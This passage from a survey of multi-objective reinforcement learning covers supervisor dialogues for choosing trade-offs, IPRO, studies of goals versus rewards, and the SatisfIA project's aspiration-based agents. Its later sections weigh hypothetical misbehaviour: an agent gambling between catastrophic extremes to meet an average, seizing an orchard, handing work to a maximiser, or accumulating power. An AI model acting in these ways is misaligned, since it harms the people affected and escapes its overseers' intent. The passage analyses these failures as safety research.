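3. For every solution v not yet shown, it calculates the expected improvement, E[max(0, u(v) − u*)], where u* is the utility of the best solution so far.
4. The supervisor sees the solution with the highest expected improvement and compares it with the current favourite.

A solution can score well in step 3 because its predicted utility is high or because its utility is still uncertain. At the start, the program assumes that utility rises in a straight line with every criterion and that all criteria matter equally. It drops this assumption after about five questions because, in simulations, the assumption helped at first but later hindered the search. The program shows the supervisor only attainable solutions, since impossible ones would waste questions and raise false hopes.

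Zintgraf and colleagues also let the supervisor insert each new solution into a ranked list. Ranking five solutions this way gives the order of all ten pairs, whereas comparing each new solution only with the current favourite gives four comparisons and may leave the order of the rest unknown.

Several later methods adapt comparisons to agents. *IMO³* (2022) improves policies using data that a different policy collected. It assumes the utility is a weighted sum and scores a dialogue by the quality of the best policy identified at the end, so a poor suggestion along the way doesn't count against it. *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (2023) proposes showing a policy as a small set of weighted example runs with the same expected value as the policy. The town-centre round would then appear as 45 parcels on four days out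 of five and 20 on the fifth, which a supervisor can picture more easily than an average of 40.

Comparisons can help even when nobody has defined the criteria numerically. Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, learn a list of rewards from comparisons of short stretches of behaviour, and *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (2025) addresses a similar problem. In Mu and colleagues' version, each comparison comes with stated weights, such as 70 percent safety and 30 percent speed. A supervisor who doesn't know how much speed to give up for safety may find it equally hard to judge behaviour under weights someone else chose. Judging is easier when all the weight is on one criterion, because the supervisor then only has to decide, for example, which ride was more comfortable.

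Zeng puts the comparisons inside the training itself. After each round the user picks a favourite from the undominated policies found so far. The program then continues training only policies whose value on each criterion is above

z − δ√|z|,

where z is the favourite's value and δ sets how much slack to allow. In tests on a simulated car and a simulated running robot, with two criteria each, this found preferred policies faster than a method without interaction when the user strongly favoured one criterion. It also risked getting stuck near an early favourite. The slack depends on the units too. With δ = 0.5, a value of 100 gets 5 percent of slack, but the same quantity recorded as 10,000 gets only 0.5 percent. The "users" in these tests were weighted sums, so the tests can't show how real people would choose.

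A program can also shorten the list before the dialogue begins. If the criteria are different people's satisfactions, one way to combine them is the p-mean,

M_p(y) = ((y₁^p + … + y_m^p) / m)^(1/p).

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the satisfaction of the worst-off person. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim et al., 2025) computes small portfolios that contain a nearly optimal policy for every p up to 1. The clinic robot has four policies, (10, 0), (0, 10), (4, 4) and (7, 2). If the portfolio contains only (10, 0) and (4, 4), the better of the two achieves at least 92 percent of the best possible score for every such p.

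### Ruling out regions with every query

The supervisor doesn't learn from any of these dialogues how much better an undiscovered policy might be. *Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2024) provides a limit on that improvement with Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO). IPRO repeatedly gives a solver a reference point and has it look for a policy that beats the point on every criterion. The solver either returns such a policy, which no other policy beats on every criterion, or reports that none exists.

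Either answer from the solver rules out part of the criterion space. If the solver returns a policy with vector v, no policy beats v on every criterion, and the program can ignore everything v dominates. If the solver finds nothing better than a reference point r, no attainable vector beats r on every criterion.

Suppose the program doesn't yet know the clinic robot's four policies, and the robot isn't allowed to randomise. Maximising deliveries to each clinic separately gives (10, 0) and (0, 10), so any other frontier policy must lie in the square between (0, 0) and (10, 10).

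1. The program tries (0, 0), and the solver returns (4, 4). Any remaining frontier policy must lie in the rectangle from (4, 0) to (10, 4) or the one from (0, 4) to (4, 10).
2. It tries (4, 0), and the solver returns (7, 2). The rectangle from (4, 0) to (10, 4) shrinks to two smaller ones, from (4, 2) to (7, 4) and from (7, 0) to (10, 2).
3. It tries (0, 4), and the solver finds nothing, which eliminates the rectangle from (0, 4) to (4, 10).
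4. It tries (4, 2) and (7, 0), and the solver finds nothing either time. No rectangles remain, so the frontier is complete.

The upper corners of the remaining rectangles limit the error at every stage. If U is the set of these corners and V the set of vectors found so far, every undiscovered frontier vector is within

max_{u in U} min_{v in V} maxᵢ |uᵢ − vᵢ|

of one in V, on every criterion. This limit is 4 boxes after step 1, 2 boxes after step 3 and zero at the end. The method also found (4, 4) and (7, 2), which no weighted sum can select.

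With an exact solver, IPRO always reaches a chosen tolerance in finitely many queries. If the tolerance is 1/k of each criterion's range and there are m criteria, it needs at most

k^m − (k − 1)^m

queries. For a tolerance of a tenth, that is 19 queries for two criteria, 271 for three and 3,439 for four. At an hour of training per query, the worst case for three criteria is 11 days and for four is nearly five months.

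In the published algorithm, a heuristic picks each reference point, and no people took part in the experiments. But each answer rules out the same region no matter who picked the point, so a supervisor could pick them instead. After step 1, a supervisor who wants the first clinic to get more than four boxes can skip step 3. One who already likes (4, 4) can look at the remaining rectangles to see the most that further searching could offer, and use that to decide whether to stop.

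These guarantees depend on the solver, and a solver that learns by trial and error may miss a policy that exists. If a later result contradicts an earlier answer, IPRO corrects the mistake and reuses as much of the later work as it can. If the solver misses a policy and no later result reveals the mistake, the region stays closed and the error limit is too low.

Röpke and colleagues tested IPRO with three learning algorithms as solvers. In a submarine task whose frontier has dents, IPRO found the whole frontier in every run with two of the three, while neither of the two methods based on weighted sums did. On a mining task whose frontier was designed to have no dents, the weighted-sum methods came slightly closer to the full frontier than IPRO. IPRO often needed more training than the other methods because it learns one policy at a time.

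### Which dialogue to use

The choice of method depends mainly on the number of criteria, how long a new policy takes to compute, and how settled the supervisor's preferences are. The table gives rough guidance based on how the methods work. A firm answer would require trials that compare all four on the same people.

| Dialogue | Number of criteria | Cost of a new policy | Supervisor's preferences |
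|---|---|---|---|
| Reference points | A few, since each goal needs a level for all of them | Can be high, with one policy per round | Rough targets that may change |
| Saying what may get worse | Can be larger, since most can stay as they are | Can be high, with one policy per round | A clear complaint about the current solution |
| Comparing or ranking | Can be larger if people can judge whole options | Low, or the set already exists | Stable but hard to put into numbers |
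| IPRO with a supervisor | Two or three | Moderate, since it may take many queries | Unsettled, with a need to know what remains |

A supervisor can also combine them, for example by using reference points to find a promising region and then ranking a few policies from it.

### What happened when people compared options

Zintgraf and colleagues first tested pairwise comparisons, rankings and clusters on simulated users with five criteria. Ranking and clustering led to better solutions than pairwise comparisons, especially when the simulated users' answers were unreliable.

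They then collected 50 responses on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants chose between job offers that differed in salary, days of working from home and length of probation. Each participant followed a written description of someone's preferences and had one minute for each type of question, in which they answered about 15 pairwise questions or 8 to 10 of another type. All types led to jobs of similar quality, so ranking had no such advantage with people as it had in the simulations. Participants still liked ranking best and clustering least, but they more often felt that the program understood them when they made pairwise comparisons.

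The preferences came from a description, so the study shows that people can apply preferences they are given, which is easier than working out their own. The Amsterdam trial involved real preferences but only two traffic experts. One began with pairwise comparisons and the other with ranking, and each could stop whenever they were satisfied.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparisons | 22 questions in 4:06 minutes | 20 questions in 2:37 minutes |
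| Ranking | 8 questions in 1:43 minutes | 12 questions in 6:14 minutes |

Both people preferred ranking. They chose the same setting when ranking but different ones when making pairwise comparisons. This may mean ranking is more reliable, but two people could easily agree by chance. Both also spent longer on whichever method came first, so the times reflect practice more than the methods. Still, it is encouraging that people found an acceptable option among 75, on 11 criteria, in a few minutes.

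The starting point may also matter. People tend to stay close to the first value they see, an effect called anchoring, and they may be reluctant to give up something a good first solution already offers. The E-NAUTILUS method tries to avoid both problems by starting from a deliberately bad point. According to Zeng, the user repeatedly chooses among several points that improve on the current one until they reach the frontier.

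The robot's supervisor might start at 0 parcels for 9 kWh and choose 20 parcels for 7 kWh over 25 parcels for 8 kWh. Each later point must improve on the last, so this choice rules out the suburbs round, which uses 9 kWh. The supervisor has made that trade-off without seeing it, because every step feels like a gain. Whether starting there leads to better choices than an ordinary starting point needs testing on people, because a simulated user with a fixed utility function can't be anchored.

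People who compare only criterion values may also overlook how the policies behave. Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Trade-offs*, examined 12 policies for a simulated car on a highway, where the objectives were speed, avoiding collisions and keeping to the right. For each policy they picked out the five most important states, meaning those with the largest gap between the expected results of the best and worst actions, and made short videos around them. (*TREX*, described in *TREX* (2026), also uses an agent's trajectories to explain multi-objective policies.)

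Osika and colleagues then grouped the policies once by results and once by behaviour, and the two groupings agreed little more than chance would produce. For example, three fast policies had similar results, but two overtook flexibly while the third kept a long distance from the car in front. The researchers suggest grouping policies by both results and behaviour and showing non-experts one typical policy from each group. Because the researchers judged the videos themselves, the study is good evidence that behaviour adds information, but not that it improves a supervisor's choice.

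### Goals and rewards in the hands of non-experts

The case for choosing goals partly assumes that people find rewards harder to write than goals. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) tested this with 30 people recruited online, 21 of whom had never taken an AI course. Half wrote objectives, and the other half predicted what an agent with a given objective would do. Everyone used both goals and rewards, in random order, in three small tasks: a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks, and a self-driving car that had to carry a passenger and charge its battery. Each task had six or seven facts that could be true or false, four or five actions, and no chance events.

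In the writing task, participants watched a video of the desired behaviour. To set a goal, they selected the facts that should be true at the end. To set a reward, they filled in a table with the points an agent would get for taking each action while each fact was true. A goal was correct if it included the required facts and any extra facts were harmless. A reward was correct if an optimal agent could follow the behaviour in the video.

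Rani and colleagues expected goals to be more accurate, but rewards did much better. The most common mistake with goals was to include a fact that was true only partway through the task, which made the goal impossible. For example, people included the robot holding the suitcase, even though the robot puts it down at the end. The researchers then ran two follow-ups, one with videos that highlighted facts becoming false, and one with only the suitcase task and points for facts alone.

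| Study | Participants | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main study | 15 | 8 of 45 (18%) | 21 of 45 (47%) |
| Clearer videos | 5 | 11 of 15 (73%) | 10 of 15 (67%) |
| Points for facts alone | 15 | 10 of 15 (67%) | 10 of 15 (67%) |

The conclusion that people use rewards about as well as goals rests mostly on the follow-ups, which had only 15 answers per method and could easily have missed a real difference. The scoring also slightly favoured rewards, because a reward that allowed optimal behaviours other than the intended one still counted as correct, while an incomplete goal counted as wrong. Without those rewards, the main study's figure for rewards falls from 47 to 38 percent, still twice the figure for goals.

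The participants nevertheless preferred goals by a wide margin. In the main study, 87 percent of those writing objectives found goals easier than rewards, and 73 percent found them more intuitive. Their average workload, on a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 20, was 9.4 for goals and 12.7 for rewards, and writing rewards took 81 percent longer. In the prediction task, participants picked the matching video out of three, and were right 93 percent of the time for goals and 91 percent for rewards. Workload and time in this task were about the same for goals and rewards, but 87 percent still found goals easier.

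These results are a reason to be cautious about claiming that people specify goals more accurately because goals feel natural. They are weaker evidence about choosing from an attainable set, because the participants already knew which behaviour they wanted and only had to encode it. They never had to decide how much energy a parcel was worth. Their goals were lists of facts with no quantities to trade off, and they weren't shown the alternatives. Someone who clicks on (40, 5) also can't make the suitcase mistake, because every option on an accurate map is attainable.

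A little evidence from engineering suggests that exploring helps. Hayes and colleagues describe two studies of a clutch that had to engage quickly and smoothly. In the earlier one, engineers wrote a single reward and got acceptable results. In the later one, a team examined the policies produced by several utility functions and found some that were better. The first reward had therefore missed something, but the people exploring were researchers, not supervisors who had never trained an agent.

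A direct test would have such supervisors specify the same task twice, once using a map of what the agent can attain and once by filling in a table of rewards. They would then watch the two resulting policies, without being told which was which, and say which they preferred.

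## Turning the chosen goal into a policy

Once the supervisor has picked a goal, such as 45 parcels for 7 kWh for the delivery robot, the agent needs a policy that achieves it. The agent can run policies the computer has already found, maximise one criterion while keeping the others within limits, or follow any policy whose expected result falls in an acceptable region. Many policies can share the same criterion vector, and these approaches differ mainly in how they choose among those policies.

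### Running a stored policy

The computer traced the attainable set by finding policies, so it can run them again. None of the robot's five policies delivers 45 parcels for 7 kWh, but the robot can average that by serving the town centre on half the days and adding the suburbs on the other half. With m criteria, reaching any point in the convex hull of the stored policies' vectors takes a mixture of at most m + 1 of those policies. A point on the frontier takes at most m.

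This takes hardly any further computation, and engineers can test the exact policies before the agent uses them. But the supervisor also has to accept everything else those policies do. If the algorithm kept the cleaning policy that sometimes breaks the vase, the supervisor can no longer choose the careful one.

### Maximising within limits

In a constrained MDP, the agent maximises the expected total of one criterion while keeping the expected totals of the others within limits. If the model is known, the linear program over expected visits finds the best policy. With a limit of 7 kWh, the robot can deliver at most 45 parcels, using the same half-and-half mixture. A limit of 8 kWh would allow 47.5, so at this point another kWh is worth 2.5 parcels. The supervisor learns this exchange rate from the solution and doesn't have to supply it.

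Many learning algorithms handle a limit by searching for the right penalty weight λ. They reward the agent with parcels − λ × energy, raising λ when energy use is above the limit and lowering it when energy use is below. For the robot, any λ slightly above 2.5 leads to (40, 5) and any λ slightly below it leads to (50, 9). The policy can therefore keep switching between the two, and only the average over many rounds comes near the goal.

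An agent may also break the limit while it is still learning. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an algorithm that keeps the expected cost within its limit in every training episode, even though the agent doesn't yet know how its environment works. Under standard assumptions, the algorithm stops after finitely many episodes with a nearly optimal policy. The limit applies to the expected cost, so the actual cost of a single episode can still exceed it.

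*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead has a program choose the goal, as a pair of targets for total reward and total cost. The program starts from targets it considers safe and spreads outwards. It accepts a new target if

u + L × distance ≤ b,

where u is a cautious estimate of the cost at a target already considered safe, L is the fastest rate at which cost can change between targets, and b is the limit. With a limit of 7 kWh, a cautious estimate of 5 kWh and L = 2, every target within a distance of 1 counts as safe. The program then looks for the highest reward among the safe targets. If L is too low, it may accept a target that breaks the limit.

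A constrained agent increases one criterion as far as its limits allow. This is what the supervisor wants if the list of criteria is complete. But if the list does not cover playgrounds, for example, the robot will cut across a playground when that saves a minute.

### Accepting a region

An aspiration set is a region of acceptable criterion vectors, and the agent must act so that its expected result falls within it. The robot's supervisor might accept anything from 38 to 46 parcels for at most 7 kWh. SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, gives the example of a system that manages the climate. Its task would be to keep global warming between zero and two degrees without reducing global GDP, rather than to maximise some function of temperature and GDP.

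The shape of the region can express a trade-off. Dima and colleagues consider an agent that should buy ten pieces of fruit, in any combination of oranges and apples, for at most €1 each. With o oranges, a apples and a total cost of c euros, the aspiration set is

{ (o, a, c) : o, a ≥ 0 and c ≤ o + a = 10 }.

The set has to be convex because the algorithm averages over actions and chance events. A supervisor can't ask for "either 3 or 7 but nothing in between", since an even mixture of 3 and 7 averages 5.

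A satisficing agent, which only has to reach some minimum, is a special case in which the region extends to the highest attainable value. Such an agent may still maximise, because the maximum is also acceptable. An aspiration set can also have an upper limit, which rules out maximising the criterion on average. In both cases, many policies usually meet the goal, and the designer can choose among them for other reasons, such as caution.

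### Carrying the aspiration from step to step

Dima and colleagues' algorithm updates the aspiration after every step, rather than having the agent pick an acceptable policy at the start and stick to it. This lets the designer influence each choice of action. The algorithm uses the sets V(s) and Q(s, a) from the backward recursion. V(s) contains the expected totals the agent can still collect from state s, and Q(s, a) contains those it can still collect from s after taking action a.

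Before the run, the computer makes two preparations:

1. It finds m + 1 reference policies whose criterion vectors surround a point in the aspiration set.
2. For each reference policy i, it calculates the expected remaining total Vᵢ(s) from every state and Qᵢ(s, a) after every action. The simplex with corners Vᵢ(s) is an inner approximation of V(s), and the simplex with corners Qᵢ(s, a) does the same for Q(s, a).

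During the run, the agent is always in some state s with a current aspiration set E, whose centre is x. It then does the following:

1. It picks a candidate action a₀ from all the available actions, by any rule the designer likes.
2. For each reference policy i, it picks another candidate aᵢ whose simplex meets the line from x to Vᵢ(s). There is always at least one, because the action that policy i itself would take qualifies.
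3. It gives every candidate its own aspiration by sliding a copy of E into that action's simplex. If the copy is too big to fit, the agent shrinks it.
4. It calculates probabilities for the candidates such that the weighted average of their aspirations lies inside E. Among these, it chooses the probabilities that make a₀ as likely as possible.
5. It draws one action at random with these probabilities, carries it out and observes the next state.
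6. It slides and, if necessary, shrinks the action's aspiration again, so that it fits the next state's simplex.

Step 4 always has a solution. The copy of E for candidate aᵢ moves from x towards Vᵢ(s), and the corners Vᵢ(s) surround x, so the agent can weight the movements so that they cancel out. At worst, a₀ gets probability zero.

Suppose there is one criterion, the aspiration is [4, 6], a₀ can still yield anything in [7, 9], and a₁ anything in [0, 3]. The agent slides [4, 6] up to [7, 9] for a₀ and down to [1, 3] for a₁. If the agent chooses a₀ with probability p and a₁ otherwise, the mixture runs from 1 + 6p to 3 + 6p, which fits inside [4, 6] only if p = 0.5.

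If the agent first halves the width of the aspiration, the copies are [7, 8] and [2, 3]. The mixture then runs from 2 + 5p to 3 + 5p, so p can range from 0.4 to 0.6, and the agent chooses 0.6. If the agent instead shrank the aspiration to a single point, the copies would be the points 7 and 3, and p could rise to 0.75. A narrower aspiration therefore gives the agent more freedom in choosing p now but leaves less freedom for later steps.

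The designer can spread this freedom over the run with a shrinking schedule. One that Dima and colleagues suggest limits the scale factor at each step to

(1 − 1/T)^(1/m),

where T is the number of steps remaining. For a run of ten steps and one criterion, the width falls to at most 90 percent of the original after one step, 80 percent after two, and zero after ten.

Step 6 has to account for chance. *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* illustrates a one-criterion version with an agent that wants 2.5 apples on average. At the market it can buy three or six. The bus has a two-thirds chance of getting it there in time, and if it arrives too late, it comes home with none. Taking the bus can therefore yield between 2 and 4 apples on average, and 2.5 is a quarter of the way along that range. If the agent reaches the market in time, its new aspiration is a quarter of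 the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75. If it doesn't, its new aspiration is 0. The overall average is still ⅔ × 3.75 = 2.5.

The rule for several criteria is similar. If the centre of the action's aspiration is a weighted average of the vectors Qᵢ(s, a), the new centre is the average of the vectors Vᵢ(s′) with the same weights, where s′ is the next state.

### Why the goal stays attainable

The proof works backwards from the end of the run, where nothing remains to collect and the aspiration is zero. For any earlier state, it assumes that the algorithm meets its aspiration from every state that can follow. The expected total after action a is then an average of acceptable values from those states, each added to what the agent collects on the way. Step 6 keeps this average inside the aspiration for a, and step 4 keeps the average over the candidate actions inside E. The same argument applies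 to each earlier step, back to the start. The aspiration always lies within an inner approximation of the attainable set, so the agent never has to achieve something impossible.

This guarantee requires a finite model with correct transition probabilities. As with the backward recursion, the agent must never return to an earlier state. The simplices must also have full dimension, which they almost always do if there are enough actions with varied consequences. The guarantee covers only the expected total, so the actual total can fall outside the aspiration. With an aspiration of [4, 6], the robot in the example above always takes a course that yields either at least 7 or at most 3.

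Whether that matters depends on the task. The household with the apple-buying agent eats 21 apples a week and wants 5 in reserve, so it asks for 21 + (5 − x) when it has x left. One week's shortfall increases the next week's order, so errors largely cancel out. They can't cancel out this way in a task the agent performs only once.

Dima and colleagues prove upper bounds on most of the computing time. If the aspiration is a simplex, choosing an action takes time at most on the order of m⁴ times the number of actions, and updating the aspiration afterwards takes at most on the order of m³ (apart from a factor for numerical precision). They conjecture, but do not prove, that the average number of tries needed to find reference policies grows in proportion to m.

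The evidence for this conjecture comes from simulations of 1,000 random environments for each number of criteria from one to eight. Each run had ten steps, with two actions per step and two possible results per action, so there were about a million possible endings. The average number of policies tried was always below 2m + 1, where m is the number of criteria, so it was below seven for three criteria. If the policies' vectors lay in uniformly random directions from the goal, the expected number would be exactly 2m + 1. The results are encouraging for random environments, but real tasks have structure that might make the search harder.

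The time needed to evaluate each reference policy grows with the number of possible transitions, which can be enormous. A robot that tracks 30 yes-or-no facts has over a billion possible states. The method is therefore practical only when somebody can supply a small model of the task.

Changing the units, for example from kWh to watt-hours, doesn't affect the guarantee, although it can lead the search to different reference policies. This is an improvement on goal programming, where the units could change the result.

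### What to do with the remaining freedom

How the agent meets its aspiration depends on the designer's rule for choosing a₀ and the other candidates. The designer can, for example, choose a rule that reduces the variation between runs. The apple-buying agent can average 2.5 apples by taking the bus as described, or by walking to the market and buying three apples with probability five-sixths and otherwise staying at home. The standard deviation is about 2.1 apples for taking the bus and 1.1 for choosing randomly between walking and staying at home.

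Dima and colleagues also propose two criteria that are meant to make the agent safer without a description of human values. The first is disordering potential, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it malfunctioned or tried to. It is the entropy of the sequence of future states under whichever policy makes that entropy largest. The computer calculates it backwards from H = 0 at the end of the run:

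H(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) (H(s′) − log P(s′ | s, a)), summing over the next states s′,

H(s) = log Σₐ exp H(s, a).

If the agent has one action left and can choose between two distinct endings, H is log 2, or about 0.7. With eight possible endings, it is about 2.1. An agent that prefers actions with low disordering potential will tend to avoid positions from which it could do many things, which should discourage it from collecting power it doesn't need.

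However, entropy counts possible futures without regard to how bad they are. If the model tracks the order of a pack of cards, an agent that can shuffle the pack has a disordering potential of at least 156, while an agent that can only decide whether to blow up a bridge might have one of 0.7. The measure is useful only if the model's states distinguish the things that matter and leave out most of what doesn't.

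The other criterion is closeness to a default policy π⁰, which the agent could learn by watching people do similar tasks. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the departure from π⁰ by adding up

log (π(a | s) / π⁰(a | s))

over the steps of the run and taking the expected value. Taking an action with probability 0.25 when people take it 1 percent of the time adds log 25, or about 3.2. This penalises strange behaviour even if nobody thought to forbid it. It works less well in situations that the people never faced, where there is no reliable default.

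Looking only one step ahead can defeat the purpose of such criteria. Suppose an agent must end the week with 14 more apples and can add or remove at most six a day. If it always keeps the remaining task as far as possible from the limit of what it can do, it adds six apples on each of the first two days. If it always takes the smallest action that still lets it finish, it does nothing for four days and then adds two, six and six. Both rules sound moderate but lead to extreme actions. Dima and colleagues therefore also describe farsighted versions, which consider later actions but require more computation.

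They advise against choosing the action with the best safety score, because a safety score can be just as incomplete as a reward. Instead, the agent draws each candidate aᵢ at random from the suitable actions with probabilities proportional to

exp(−β Σⱼ αⱼ gⱼ(a)),

where gⱼ(a) is the penalty on criterion j, αⱼ is its weight, and β controls how strongly the penalties count. If one action has a total penalty of 1 and the other a penalty of 3, then β = 1 gives the better one a probability of 88 percent and β = 0.1 gives it 55 percent.

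The reasoning is that an action chosen at random from many adequate ones is unlikely to be unusual in a harmful way. Suppose one of 100 adequate actions is disastrous in a way that no criterion measures. An agent that maximises a faulty score may pick it every time, while one that chooses at random will pick it 1 percent of the time. But over 100 such choices, the random agent has a 63 percent chance of at least one disaster. Randomising helps with rare, hidden dangers, and it makes sense to exclude known dangers outright.

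### Convex constraints and quantilizers

Sobhan Miryoosefi and colleagues had already used convex sets as goals in *Reinforcement learning with convex constraints* (2019). Their agent learns a policy whose expected vector of discounted totals lies in the given set. It doesn't need a model, whereas Dima and colleagues' algorithm plans with one.

With a correct model, the planning algorithm meets a feasible aspiration exactly, using a fixed number of computing steps for each action, whereas the learning method guarantees that the distance from the set shrinks as training continues. According to Dima and colleagues, the learning method appears to need up to the order of 1/ε² rounds to get the error below ε. Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 could take 100 times as many rounds. They suggest that a learning version of their own algorithm might need far fewer, since it has to learn only the reference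 policies. This depends on their unproved conjecture, and the learned policies would also have errors.

A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, also avoids choosing the highest-scoring action. It starts with a base distribution of actions, such as what people usually do, ranks the actions by expected return, and picks at random from the top few percent. If it uses the top 10 percent, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as in the base distribution. A disastrous action that people take once in 1,000 cases therefore has a probability of at most 1 percent.

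Dima and colleagues' algorithm has no such limit unless the designer adds one, because people may hardly ever take the actions that keep the average in place. A quantilizer, however, doesn't guarantee any particular result, and it needs a single score to rank actions. Its safety limit also weakens over time if it chooses separately at each step. With a limit of ten times per step, a particular sequence of three actions could become up to 1,000 times as likely. Quantilizing over whole policies avoids this, but there are usually far too many policies to rank.

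### Is a non-maximising agent safer?

The main argument for aspirations is that maximising an incomplete objective tends to sacrifice whatever the objective leaves out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this with a model in which resources are limited and the agent's objective covers only some of the attributes its user cares about. Heitzig has used this model to argue that an agent with a moderate target would do less damage to the omitted attributes.

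Suppose, for example, that the delivery robot has ten hours to divide between deliveries, which the supervisor measures, and driving carefully, which nobody measures. If it spends x hours on deliveries and y on care, the true value is √x + √y. Maximising deliveries means x = 10 and y = 0, for a value of 3.2. With an aspiration of x = 7 and the other three hours spent on care, the value is 4.4, close to the maximum of 4.5.

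But the aspiration gives the robot no reason to spend those three hours on care. If it wastes them, the value is only 2.6, which is worse than maximising. A moderate target helps only if the agent leaves spare resources alone or uses them roughly as people would. The safety case therefore depends on the secondary criteria, and closeness to a default policy seems the most useful one here.

There is little experimental evidence either way. The simulations in the 2024 paper measure computing effort, and an accompanying video shows a single run on a grid of 25 squares. *Aspiration-based Q-Learning*, which came out of a two-month internship with Heitzig, adapts two standard learning algorithms to aim for a given expected total. It reports promising preliminary results, including on multi-armed bandits (problems in which the agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs). The project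 later switched from learning to planning because problems with the learning algorithms made it harder to study aspirations.

SatisfIA doesn't seem to have published any major results in 2025 or 2026. Heitzig's latest post in the project's series dates from July 2024, and *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs*, the index of the series, still listed the same five posts in January 2026. The February 2025 version of the paper makes only slight corrections. For now, the safety claim has to rest on argument, and there are several serious objections to it.

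An agent can meet a goal set for an average by randomizing between extreme outcomes. Suppose a climate-managing agent should keep the expected temperature change at zero and can cool the planet by 10 °C or warm it by 20 °C. It could meet its goal by cooling with probability two-thirds and warming with probability one-third. *Aspiration-based designs 2* gives a similar example, with an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, and calls this way of meeting the goal catastrophic for safety.

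The algorithm is meant to choose intermediate actions where they exist. In the one-criterion example above, an action that could yield anything in [3, 7] would keep the aspiration [4, 6] unchanged, and the agent could take it with certainty. A rule that prefers action aspirations close to the current one would select it. But the guarantee doesn't require such a rule, so a supervisor who wants to rule out extremes should add limits on them to the aspiration. For example, the probability of a temperature change above 2 °C could be a second criterion, with an upper limit of 0.1 percent. This works only for extremes that somebody has thought of and whose probability the model can predict that precisely.

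**The algorithm itself may turn the agent into a maximiser or minimiser.** In the one-criterion version, if the current aspiration lies below everything an action can yield, the agent sets that action's aspiration to the lowest possible value. If it then takes the action, it behaves exactly like a minimiser for the rest of the run. *Aspiration-based designs 2* acknowledges this and suggests replacing the maximising and minimising policies that define the range with more moderate ones. The agent would then be unable to meet some strictly attainable goals, which may be an acceptable tradeoff.

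An agent could also try to maximise the probability of meeting its goal. If it has to fetch 20 apples, it might take over the orchard to be completely sure of getting them. Heitzig proposes that the supervisor specify a probability of success well below 100 percent. The aspiration also needs an upper limit, as in "90 to 95 percent", because "at least 90 percent" would still allow the agent to maximise.

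**The agent may build a maximiser.** The easiest way to meet an aspiration might be to hand the task to another system that maximises. The SatisfIA researchers recognise this problem and suggest that the agent might need a rule against causing others to maximise, but they consider the problem outside the project's scope for now. A model that includes the other system could in principle reveal that system's high disordering potential, but an agent that delegates work to software may have no such model, so the objection remains unanswered.

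**Power may be useful for moderate goals too.** If most policies that meet an aspiration pass through states with many options, an agent that picks one of these policies at random will usually acquire those options. Heitzig replies that such counting arguments assume a uniformly random choice, while his agents would use safety criteria to avoid unnecessary power. That is a fair reply, but the paper also recommends randomising as a safety measure, and the more the agent relies on chance, the more the counting argument applies to it.

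Some critics think the focus on maximising is a distraction, because any highly capable agent with the wrong goals is dangerous. An agent that turns only a tenth of the world into paperclips could still do enormous harm. Heitzig agrees that avoiding maximisation isn't sufficient, though he considers it necessary and points out that people might survive losing a tenth of the world. But even a moderate specification can be wrong, and the supervisor still has to choose a good region.

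*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that approximation, estimation and optimisation errors prevent trained models from perfectly satisfying their objectives, however good the specification is. These errors are a reason not to trust an agent trained to maximise, but they could also make a trained agent fail to meet an aspiration. SatisfIA therefore writes the decision algorithm by hand and learns only the world model. This keeps training errors out of the rule for choosing actions, but errors in the learned model can still make the agent miss its target.

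Heitzig argues that a utility function may fit an agent's choices without playing any part in its decisions. This is a reply to the objection that any agent that doesn't make self-defeating trades is maximising something, so a non-maximising agent is impossible or irrational. For any deterministic program, an observer can define a function that is 1 for the program's actual output and 0 for every other output. The program maximises this function, but nobody used it to find the output. Similarly, the reward of +1 for copying a policy that the supervisor has already chosen adds nothing to the choice.

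An agent with an aspiration for its expected total can also violate the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. If its aspiration is exactly 5, it rejects a certain 0 and a certain 10 but accepts an even chance of either. An expected-utility maximiser can never prefer a lottery to both of its possible results.

An agent with a certain 10 would pay a small fee to exchange it for the lottery, but Dima and colleagues' agent has no reason to pay for another lottery afterward. It remembers the aspiration that belongs to the action it drew, so after the lottery its aspiration is 10 if it won and 0 if it lost. Someone could exploit the agent by charging it repeatedly only if something reset its aspiration to 5 after each draw, which could happen if a designer starts a new episode in the middle of a task.

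## Learning the attainable set when there is no model

The algorithm that steers an agent towards an aspiration needs correct transition probabilities, and so do the methods that trace the attainable set by exact optimisation. Engineers rarely have these probabilities for a robot. They usually have the robot itself or a physics simulator. They can't optimise over either one exactly, but they can run it many times, and reinforcement learning needs only those runs.

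With a known model, each exact optimisation gives an attainable point and a half-space that contains every attainable point. Learning gives only an attainable point, because training can stop early or get stuck. Suppose the delivery robot trains on the reward parcels − 3 × energy and ends with a policy that delivers 38 parcels for 5.2 kWh. The supervisor knows that (38, 5.2) is attainable, as far as test runs can show, but has no way of knowing that the town-centre round would have scored 25 instead of 22.4.

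Learning therefore produces an inner approximation of the attainable set, made up of the outcomes that trained policies reach. An empty area on the map may be impossible to reach, or nobody may have trained a policy that reaches it. The advantage is that every point on the map comes with a policy that is ready to run.

Most of these algorithms also discard dominated policies, so they learn only the frontier rather than the whole attainable set. If a criterion, such as the reservoir's water level, has a desired range, the designer has to convert that criterion into a distance from the range before training.

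### What the algorithms try to find

The usual target is a coverage set. Let U be a class of utility functions and X the set of all available policies. A set of policies C is a coverage set for U if, for every u in U,

max { u(f(π)) : π in C } = max { u(f(π)) : π in X }.

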